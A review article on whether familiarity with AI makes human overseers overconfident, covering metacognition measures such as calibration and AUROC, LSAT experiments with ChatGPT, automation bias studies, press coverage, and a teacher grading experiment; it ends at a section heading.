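# Does familiarity with AI make people overconfident when they oversee it?

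## What it means to judge one's own oversight well

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces or does and stepping in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such people for high-risk systems. Overseers include raters, who compare a model's answers; red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour; monitors, who watch a system at work; and reviewers and auditors, who go over its output.

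In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour, developers train the model towards the answers that raters preferred, so the model can learn a rater's mistakes. Overseers also have to decide whether a model's conduct in a safety test was harmful and whether an alarm from a monitoring system was real. AI systems now do part of this checking, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement".

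An overseer's confidence also affects what an institution does, because a reviewer who feels sure signs off instead of asking for a second opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found the survey too weak for that purpose in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical answer available was "<50% chance", which covers both 1% and 49%. Five people first gave other answers,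 and Anthropic went back to them to clarify. METR also doubted, from its own trials with software developers, that people's answers about AI's effects on their work are well calibrated. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on outside evidence. Nobody showed that the 16 staff members were wrong, but there was no way to tell how reliable their confidence was.

People who oversee AI usually work with it for a living, and organisations often pick them because they know AI well or use it heavily. In some studies, including an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school test questions, those who rated their AI literacy higher tended to overestimate their own scores more. Other studies have found that familiarity has no effect or the opposite effect.

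A code reviewer needs one skill to decide whether a program contains a bug and another to judge how likely that decision is to be right. Psychologists call the second skill metacognition, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out how to measure it separately from the first. A reviewer can be good at finding bugs but poor at knowing when to doubt a verdict, or the reverse. However, metacognition requires some skill at the task itself, because a reviewer who is purely guessing cannot tell which verdicts are right.

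### What "familiarity" can mean

"Familiarity with AI" covers three different things. Self-rated AI literacy is how well people say they understand and use AI, on questionnaire items such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". Heavy use is how often and how long someone has worked with AI systems. Training about AI is a course, workshop or briefing on how the systems work and fail. Domain expertise is separate from these and means skill in the subject being judged, such as programming or medicine, though people may call someone with any of the four an "expert reviewer". Real oversight jobs draw on more than one of these. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the typical overseer as either a domain expert, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or an oversight expert trained to detect AI failures.

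The kinds of familiarity tend to occur together in the same person. *Meta AI literacy scale*, a validation study of the MAILS self-rating questionnaire, found higher self-ratings among people who used AI more and among people who spent more time learning about it. A study that measures only one kind of familiarity therefore also partly measures the others.

Self-ratings are nevertheless a poor guide to how people perform on a test. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that gave the same people both a questionnaire and an objective test of AI literacy, and found a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The exact figure deserves little weight, because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the MAILS questionnaire, and the largest reports a p-value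 that does not fit its sample size. But a different team also found weak correlations. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, tested 288 Taiwanese schoolteachers and found twelve correlations between self-rated and tested components, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24. Yet 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales identified in an earlier systematic review rely on self-report. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that such scales measure what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself.

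The teacher study is weak evidence on whether training makes people overconfident. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into groups with similar profiles. Among the 186 who had already had some instruction in AI literacy, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 without instruction. Another 38 of the instructed teachers rated themselves low but had average scores, and the researchers conclude that, overall, prior learning goes with fewer extreme mismatches. The teachers did not guess their scores, so "overestimation" here means ranking higher among colleagues on the questionnaire than on the test. The study also can't isolate the effect of instruction, because the researchers did not decide who received it.

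Heavy use, training, domain expertise and self-rated AI literacy are likely to affect confidence differently. Heavy users see many outputs, but they learn from errors only if they discover them. Training can teach people what typical failures look like without giving them practice in finding them. Domain experts can work out the answer independently, and knowing about AI doesn't let people do this in a subject they don't know. Self-rated AI literacy is a problematic predictor of overconfidence because it is itself a confidence judgment. People who tend to rate all their abilities highly will score high on the questionnaire and also guess high about their test score. A correlation between the two could therefore come entirely from that tendency rather than from knowledge of AI.

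Some questionnaires are still useful. Verí describes Lau and colleagues' scale of critical thinking in AI use, which asks people about their habits of verifying and reflecting. Those who scored higher also judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool. Asking people about their checking habits may be more informative than asking about their competence.

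### Knowing AI and having its help

Familiarity with AI is also different from having AI available during the task. An experiment that gives only some people an assistant measures the effect of help. Measuring the effect of familiarity requires comparing people who differ in it while they do the same task under the same conditions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises the law school test experiment as finding that AI help raised scores by about 3 points, while people overestimated their scores by about 4. That overestimate alone doesn't show whether the people who knew AI best overestimated the most.

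Help can change an overseer's judgment a good deal, whoever the overseer is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. Showing them the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while showing only the search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. When the AI's own answer was wrong, the majority view of three unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw three candidate answers from the same AI model. Accuracy across all questions was nearly the same in both conditions (62.5% unaided and 61.7% aided) because the aided raters did better on questions the AI got right. An overall score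 would therefore have hidden that they corrected fewer of the AI's errors, which is the purpose of oversight. The study did not randomly assign raters to conditions, so the comparison is suggestive, but all the raters came from one recruitment pool of people who do AI-related tasks, and differences in familiarity are unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

### Four measures of confidence

*Overestimation* needs only one guess per person. If $S$ is someone's true score and $\hat S$ their own estimate of it, then

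$$\text{overestimation} = \hat S - S .$$

A person who believes they got 17 questions right but got 13 overestimates their score by 4. This measure is easy to collect, and many studies of familiarity use it. Fleming and Lau point out that a single guess cannot distinguish a general habit of sounding confident from an inability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones.

The remaining measures require the overseer to state a confidence in every verdict. The confidence in verdict $i$ is $f_i$, a probability between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number of verdicts is $N$, and the share that are right is $\bar c$.

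*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. When a well-calibrated person says 70%, they are right about 70% of the time. To compute it, one groups together the $N_j$ verdicts with the same stated confidence $f_j$, finds the share $\bar c_j$ of them that are right, and averages the squared gaps:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j\,(f_j - \bar c_j)^2 .$$

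A score of zero is perfect. A rougher measure is a person's mean confidence minus the share of their judgments that were right, which is positive when they are overconfident. Most people are overconfident by this measure in most tasks psychologists have tried.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a person's right verdicts from the wrong ones. Other fields call it metacognitive sensitivity or resolution, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For every possible cut-off on the confidence scale, one plots the share of right verdicts above the cut-off against the share of wrong verdicts above it, and takes the area under the resulting curve. The area has a simple meaning. Pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence,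 with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f_{\text{right}} > f_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f_{\text{right}} = f_{\text{wrong}}) .$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Real values usually fall well short of 1. In Shi and colleagues' data, two AI models' stated confidence in their own answers reached 0.73 and 0.68, and agreement within groups of human raters reached 0.64.

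The AUROC doesn't depend on the general level of confidence, so it stays the same if an overseer adds five points to every rating. It does depend on how hard the task is. The same person's confidence will seem to discriminate better between right and wrong verdicts on easy material. This affects comparisons between experts and novices, since experts find the task easier. To correct for it, Fleming and Lau recommend a ratio called metacognitive efficiency, meta-*d*′/*d*′. The denominator, *d*′, measures how well a person tells, for example, faulty outputs from sound ones. The numerator is the *d*′ that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that confidence draws on all the information behind the verdicts, and 0.7 means that it draws on only 70%.

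Finally, the *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - c_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. It mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination in one number, but it also splits into them:

$$B = \bar c\,(1-\bar c) + C - R, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j\,(\bar c_j - \bar c)^2 .$$

The share of right verdicts determines the term $\bar c(1-\bar c)$. The calibration term $C$ adds a penalty, and the resolution term $R$ gives credit for sorting right and wrong verdicts into different confidence levels.

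### Two overseers compared

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 outputs and each is right on 80. Anna reports 80% confidence every time. Ben reports 95% confidence on the 80 verdicts that are right and 60% on the 20 that are wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts right | 80% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 8 points |
| Calibration term $C$ | 0 | 0.074 |
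| Resolution term $R$ | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 |

Anna's calibration is perfect and her discrimination nil. Her Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. Ben's is $0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.074$, less than half of hers, although he is the overconfident one. (His 8 points conceal two errors: he is 5 points too modest on his right verdicts and 60 points too sure on his wrong ones.)

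Now suppose their employer can re-check only 20 of each person's verdicts, and sends the least confident ones to a second reviewer who never makes mistakes. The reviewer receives all 20 of Ben's mistakes, so his total rises to 100 right out of 100. Anna's ratings are all the same, so the employer has to pick 20 of her verdicts at random. These contain four mistakes on average, which brings her total to 84. Ben is therefore more useful to the employer, even though he is more overconfident. His overconfidence is also easier to correct for. Once the employer learns how often Ben is right when he says 60%, they can adjust that figure, but no adjustment to Anna's constant 80% can show which of her verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

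Ben would still do harm in an organisation that took his confidence ratings at face value. If it accepted every verdict he gave with more than 50% confidence, all 20 of his mistakes would go through. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models' confidence scores. Poor calibration causes the user to misread the score, whereas zero sensitivity leaves the score uninformative. So a finding that people familiar with AI overestimate themselves does not by itself show that they are worse overseers. That depends on whether they still know which of their verdicts to doubt, and on how their employer uses their confidence ratings.

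### Automation bias, the Dunning–Kruger effect and scalable oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Domain expertise reduced the bias but did not remove it, as the share that very experienced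 readers rated correctly still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst at a task overestimate their performance the most. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack skill also lack the insight to notice it. Critics answer that much of the pattern is statistical. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) stress that the scale has boundaries, so someone at the very bottom can err only upwards. Luck also contributes, because low scorers include people who had a bad day and reasonably estimated their score closer to their usual level. *Skill and self-knowledge* removed the artefact of luck by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. The effect remained, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and error in estimating one's own score, but performance itself accounted for nearly all of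 it and differences in insight for almost none. The effect concerns skill at the task, so it bears on domain expertise and does not directly predict anything about people who merely use AI a lot.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are, often with help from AI. In debate, for instance, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. Such methods fail if the judge favours the system from the start, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why even highly trained judges might. Someone paid to evaluate a model has grounds to think that it is extremely competent, and can easily go on to assume that it is right, or well-intentioned, in the case under review.

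## Law school test questions solved with ChatGPT

The idea that AI literacy goes with overconfidence comes mainly from two experiments in a preprint by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, and accounts of the journal article give the same participant numbers and main results.

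In Study 1, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The problems require no knowledge of law. One gives a short argument about whether people can fool lie detectors and asks what its author implies. Each problem appeared beside ChatGPT (GPT-4o, May 2024 version). People had to send it at least one prompt per problem and could click a button to copy the question into the chat. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they guessed how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly using the AI.

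Participants averaged 12.98 correct answers but guessed they had 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5 questions. Nobody scored above 16, so the average guess was higher than anyone's actual score. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people answered the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people using it.

Participants' confidence only weakly predicted which answers were right. It averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. The mean AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, it was no better than chance (0.5).

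### Payment for accurate guesses, and a group without AI

People in Study 1 had no particular reason to estimate their scores carefully, so in Study 2 the researchers promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate was close to their actual score, though they eventually paid it to everyone. They also added a group that worked without AI. The analysis included 452 people, 245 with ChatGPT and 207 without.

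| Study 2 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (of 20) | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average guess | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence on right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised scores and guesses by about the same amount, so the overestimate was as large without it. The confidence sliders even suggest that people without AI were further off. Their confidence averaged about 75 while they got 49% of answers right, compared with about 85 and 67% in the ChatGPT group. (The slider did not ask for a probability, so this comparison is rough.)

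AI users in Study 1 appeared more biased than the people in Jansen's sample, but the two studies were run years apart. Study 2 is the better test, though the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, and only 5 of the 250 with it. The two experiments clearly show that people who use ChatGPT overestimate their scores, but they don't show that ChatGPT is the reason.

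### The literacy questionnaire

After working on the problems, the ChatGPT users in both studies filled in SNAIL, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". It has 31 self-rating items in three groups. *Technical understanding* covers how AI systems work, *critical appraisal* covers judging them and their output, and *practical application* covers using them. In Study 1, people rated themselves lowest on technical understanding, with an average of 3.8, compared with 5.0 on each of the other two.

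The table gives the correlations between these self-ratings and what happened in the task. Correlations in bold differ from zero at the 5% level.

| | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation, Study 1 | **0.21** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Overestimation, Study 2 | **0.20** | **0.14** | 0.09 |
| Guessed score, Study 1 | **0.17** | **0.14** | 0.10 |
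| Guessed score, Study 2 | **0.18** | **0.21** | **0.19** |
| True score, Study 1 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| True score, Study 2 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average confidence, Study 1 | **0.13** | **0.25** | **0.24** |
| Average confidence, Study 2 | **0.21** | **0.14** | **0.22** |
| AUROC, Study 1 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| AUROC, Study 2 | **−0.21** | −0.12 | **−0.15** |

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, but the link is too weak to predict well how far off any one person's guess will be. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variance in overestimation. In Study 1, the average person overestimated their score by 3.5 questions, and someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated by about 0.8 of a question more.

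The AUROC rows, which measure how well people told their right answers from their wrong ones, matter more for oversight. Study 1 found no link between AUROC and literacy. In Study 2, people who rated their technical understanding or practical application higher had slightly lower AUROCs. The two results are compatible, and averaging them gives a correlation of about −0.16 for technical understanding, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.07. The difference is tiny in practice. In Study 2, each additional standard deviation of self-rated technical understanding went with an AUROC about 0.025 lower.

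Even that small difference may come from the slider, because someone who puts most answers near "certain" has little room to rate some higher than others. In Study 2, more confident people had lower AUROCs, both with ChatGPT (a correlation of −0.23) and without it (−0.24).

### How the press reported it

Fernandes and colleagues call the Study 1 correlations "rather small" and list self-reported literacy among the study's limitations. But their abstract refers to participants "with more technical knowledge of AI", although they didn't measure anyone's knowledge. News reports moved further from the data. In Aalto University's press release on the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, co-author Robin Welsch says "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which presents literacy as the cause. The release also describes a "reversal" of the Dunning–Kruger effect,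 but self-rated literacy was almost unrelated to skill at the problems.

WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, referred to "people who possess greater technical knowledge about AI". The headline of Live Science's *The more that people use AI* replaced the study's measure with how much people use AI, and the article singled out "the most experienced AI users". A manager who read only that headline might stop assigning heavy users to review work, even though Fernandes and colleagues report no measure of AI use. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* was more careful, but it too suggested that AI help inflates confidence, and it did not mention that people working alone overestimated themselves just as much in Study 2.

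The press release also says that people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question. In Study 1, however, they sent 11,944 prompts, an average of 2.4 per question. About three-quarters of these were more or less copies of the question, so most people may still have just pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

### Do some people just rate everything highly?

A general habit of rating oneself highly could produce the correlation between literacy and overestimation, since both rest on self-assessments. Several results fit this explanation. People who rated their literacy higher made higher guesses and were more confident, but they did not score higher. Critical appraisal and practical application correlated at 0.81 in Study 1 and 0.83 in Study 2, as if many people were giving a single overall rating of themselves. In the studies Verí pooled, self-rated AI literacy was almost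 unrelated to tested literacy.

However, a habit of rating everything highly should affect all three scales in the same way, and technical understanding was more strongly correlated with overestimation than practical application was. Based on the published correlations, adjusting for people's practical application scores leaves a correlation between technical understanding and overestimation of 0.22 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, no weaker than before the adjustment. Adjusting instead for people's average confidence in their answers leaves 0.19 in Study 1 and 0.13 in Study 2. This habit may therefore explain some of the correlation, especially in Study 2, but probably not all of it.

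What remains could be an effect of real technical knowledge. It could also be overclaiming, since some people say they understand technical matters that they know only vaguely, and they might also be generous when guessing their scores. SNAIL can't distinguish between these explanations, but an objective test could. One such test is GLAT (the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test), which scores answers to questions about generative AI. If people with high GLAT scores overestimated more, knowledge would be the likelier explanation. If only people with high self-ratings and low GLAT scores did, the explanation would be overclaiming. Fernandes and colleagues did not give their participants an objective test of this kind.

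A study of news headlines shows why general and specific confidence should be measured separately. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge whether headlines were accurate. Confidence in a particular judgment was associated with being right, whereas confidence in one's general abilities was associated with being wrong. A literacy questionnaire measures something closer to general confidence. If the same holds for AI oversight, an overseer's high opinion of their own AI skills could be a mild warning sign, even though their confidence in individual verdicts would still be useful.

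### Overrating ChatGPT

People may also have misjudged the tool more than themselves. After Study 1, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74 of the 20 problems, about 4 more than its actual average of 13.65. They estimated their joint score with ChatGPT at 16.50, a little below their estimate for the tool alone. The true joint score was also a little below the tool's, so they judged the difference roughly correctly but overestimated both scores. Somebody who takes most answers from ChatGPT and believes that it gets 18 out of 20 right will naturally guess about 17 for their own score.

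The average of 17.74 may be too high, because its standard deviation of 8.65 is impossible if every guess lies between 0 and 20. Some people must have entered larger numbers. But the 59 people who scored exactly 14, whose guesses show no sign of this problem, also put ChatGPT at 17.7 on average.

This explanation is also incomplete. The people without AI in Study 2 had no tool to overrate, but they still overestimated by 3.9 questions. Something else must have caused their error, such as the difficulty of noticing a flaw in an argument that has already convinced you. ChatGPT may have replaced one source of error with another of about the same size.

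Overrating the model is at least as dangerous in an overseer as overrating oneself, because it leads people to let faulty output through. But organisations have a more obvious remedy for it, which is to show overseers how often the model is wrong on the kind of material they review. If people are overrating the model rather than themselves, the size of the overestimate also depends on the model. GPT-4o got about a third of these problems wrong, and current models are much stronger. If people today guessed 17 with a tool that scored 19, they would be underestimating themselves, even though their attitude to AI was the same.

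It is unclear whether overrating ChatGPT also explains the literacy result. It would if people who claim more technical understanding also expect more from ChatGPT. The preprint's correlation tables leave out the guesses about ChatGPT, but the data are public, so someone could check.

### Did the Dunning–Kruger effect disappear?

The most widely repeated claim from the study is that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanishes when people use AI. This comes from a statistical model that treats each person's score and guess as two noisy readings of one underlying skill. For person $i$ with skill $\theta_i$,

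$$\text{score}_i \sim \text{Binomial}\big(20,\ \Phi(\theta_i)\big), \qquad \text{guess}_i \sim \text{Binomial}\left(20,\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + b}{\sigma}\right)\right).$$

The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns skill into a probability of solving a problem. The bias $b$ is the same for everyone in a group, and when it is positive, the group guesses too high. The noise $\sigma$ measures how poorly guesses follow skill. When $\sigma$ is above 1, weak and strong performers guess similar scores. Weak performers then overestimate their scores a lot, while strong performers overestimate theirs only slightly or underestimate them, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. When $\sigma$ is 1 and $b$ is positive, the whole group is simply too optimistic.

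In Study 1, the model's estimate of $\sigma$ was 1.78 for Jansen's sample without AI and 1.01 for people with ChatGPT. The bias $b$ was 0.23 without AI and 0.45 with it. Under the estimates for people without AI, a person with enough skill to get 5 of 20 questions right would guess about 8, and a person with enough skill to get 15 right would guess about 14. Under the estimates for ChatGPT users, they would guess about 8 and 17. The pattern disappears because the strong performer becomes overconfident too, while the weak performer is as wrong as before.

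In the raw scores, however, the 110 lowest scorers in Study 1 overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions on average, and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. The lowest scorers also overestimated more in Study 2, with and without AI. In Study 2, the model's estimate of $\sigma$ was again higher without AI (1.53) than with it (1.13), but the intervals around the two estimates overlap.

There was also little variation in skill to model. Because everyone could copy from the same assistant, 136 of the 246 people in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16. Much of the remaining spread may reflect which answers ChatGPT gave each person. Fernandes and colleagues concede that the AI may have left people equally skilled and equally unaware, which would not mean that weak performers gained insight.

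*Beyond the Steeper Curve* uses the same results to criticise the popular idea that AI pushes people further up the Dunning–Kruger curve. That idea covers only competence and self-assessment. Because a novice can use AI to produce expert-looking work, an explanation also has to include the quality of the output and how well confidence matches accuracy. The paper proposes "metacognitive decoupling", in which AI improves people's output much more than their understanding, and they judge themselves by the output. It predicts that this happens less when people can gauge their performance independently, for example through domain expertise or outside feedback. The hypothesis is useful for choosing overseers because it suggests that knowledge of the subject, rather than knowledge of AI, protects against overconfidence. But the paper synthesises other people's experiments without adding new data,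 and part of its hypothesis fits poorly with Study 2. If people judged themselves by AI output and became worse calibrated as a result, the ChatGPT group should have overestimated more than the group without AI, but it did not.

### AI help raises confidence even when the AI is wrong

Other experiments varied how often the AI was right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They let two-thirds of the people consult a chatbot, which they had set up to give the correct answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest. People got 46% of the puzzles right without the chatbot, 71% with it when it was correct, and 32% with it when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Overall confidence was 77% among people with access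 to the chatbot and 65% among those without. People who had received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions that the AI almost always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The fifth experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, and the result was much the same.

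Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some other participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI slightly less and got 17% of answers right with it, but their average confidence was still about 74.

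Placed side by side, the experiments show confidence rising with AI help regardless of what the help did to accuracy.

| | How often the AI was right | Change in accuracy with AI | Change in confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, Study 2 | 68% | +18 points | about +10 points |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | about half the time | about +5 points | +12 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | almost never | −18 points | +46 points |

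The tasks and confidence questions differ, so the sizes in the table aren't strictly comparable. Still, the table shows why Fernandes and colleagues found no extra overestimation with ChatGPT. It was right often enough for people's scores to rise along with their confidence. With a worse assistant or a harder task, their confidence would have risen more than their scores.

These effects are also larger than any associated with scores on the literacy questionnaire. In the LSAT studies, people whose self-rated literacy was one standard deviation higher were roughly 2 to 4 points more confident. An organisation worried about overconfidence should probably focus more on whether reviewers see an AI's answer before forming their own than on how reviewers rate their AI skills. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how models fail would help. This idea has since been tested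 with students in workshops on questioning AI.

Confidence still partly predicted accuracy in Shaw and Nave's third study, in which 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle. They were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, but among answers given with AI available, 10 more points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct. Money and immediate feedback on each answer also led people to reject more of the wrong advice, 42% instead of 20%. Such feedback is easy to provide in a training exercise, but real oversight often lacks it because nobody knows the right answer yet.

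People sometimes underestimate their scores instead. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people in five conditions, one without AI, to predict their scores on a six-question final test. On average, they underestimated by 0.9 of a question in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group with AI only, and the differences among the five conditions were not significant. The two groups' AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.70, noticeably better than in the LSAT studies. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which may partly explain the contrast.

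### Solving problems and checking answers

The LSAT participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help and were not asked to find its mistakes, so they were not acting as overseers. When they described how they had worked, 145 of the 246 in Study 1 said things that the researchers classed as a high level of trust, such as "blindly trusted". Another 31 described ChatGPT as a partner. Only 53 used it to verify answers they had worked out themselves, which is the closest thing in the study to checking one judgment against another.

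The preprint lists this last group's average score as 10.5, but 53 whole-number scores can't average exactly 10.5. The figures in the row below, 13.3 correct answers and an estimate of 16.3, fit a group of 53, so the two rows were probably swapped. If so, the people who checked overestimated their scores by 3.0 questions, compared with 3.8 for the trusting group and 5.1 for those who saw the AI as a partner. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the approach made no visible difference, but they report no statistical test of it. A test on the corrected groups would be useful because employers can require people to work out their own answer before looking at the AI's.

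*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, comes closer to oversight because its participants judged material instead of producing it. It measured three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's score, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too sure of one's answers. People who rated their AI literacy one standard deviation higher were more overconfident on all three, by 0.26 to 0.48 of a standard deviation, which is a stronger link than in the LSAT studies. People who reported using generative AI more were also more overconfident, by 0.11 to 0.16.

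Literacy was again a self-rating, so the objection about people who rate everything highly applies here too. It applies less to reported use, since people don't have to judge their own ability to say how often they use a tool, and the link to overconfidence was much weaker for that measure. Unlike in the LSAT study, people with higher literacy and heavier use also performed better, but their self-assessments rose by more than their performance. An employer who rejected them for being overconfident would end up with less accurate reviewers, so it would make more sense to hire them and discount their stated confidence.

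## Teachers checking AI grades, and a nine-country experiment on AI advice

Checking grades is closer to real oversight than solving law school questions with ChatGPT. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece one piece of student work in their own subject. The work always came with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10, and the teachers entered the grade they thought it deserved.

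The researchers randomly varied whether the grade of 5 was attributed to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The work had five answers, and a checklist showed which were correct. Four were correct in the harsh version, so the fair grade was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair grade was 2. Anyone who counted the correct answers could see that the grade was three points off. The researchers chose the grades themselves, so the "AI" and "colleague" versions differed only in the label. They had first checked that ChatGPT made similar mistakes.

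The outcome measure, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between a teacher's grade and the fair one:

$$\text{gap}_i = |\,\text{teacher's grade}_i - \text{fair grade}_i\,| .$$

A gap of 0 means the teacher corrected the error completely, and a gap of 3 usually means they left the 5 unchanged.

| | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI grade | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
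|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers stayed about 0.30 points further from the fair grade if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. This is equivalent to one more teacher in ten leaving the 5 alone instead of raising it to 8. The paper's abstract reports the difference as 22%, which is 0.30 divided by the 1.38-point gap for colleagues' grades. The 0.30 comes from a model that adjusts for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, so 22% may overstate the difference.

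Teachers also left nearly half of the original error uncorrected, on average, when they thought a colleague had made it. Despite the checklist, their grades were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair one. Most of the uncorrected error therefore had nothing to do with AI. Some of it may be disagreement about the fair grade, since teachers could differ on how many marks an answer deserved. No group graded the same work without first seeing a 5, so the experiment can't separate such disagreement from the influence of that number.

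The AI label made no significant difference to lenient grades, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues also tested directly whether the label mattered more for harsh grades, and found that it did. However, the two estimates in the table are only about 1.4 standard errors apart if treated as independent, so the difference between harsh and lenient grades is less certain than the effect for harsh grades.

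### Did teachers think the AI was more able?

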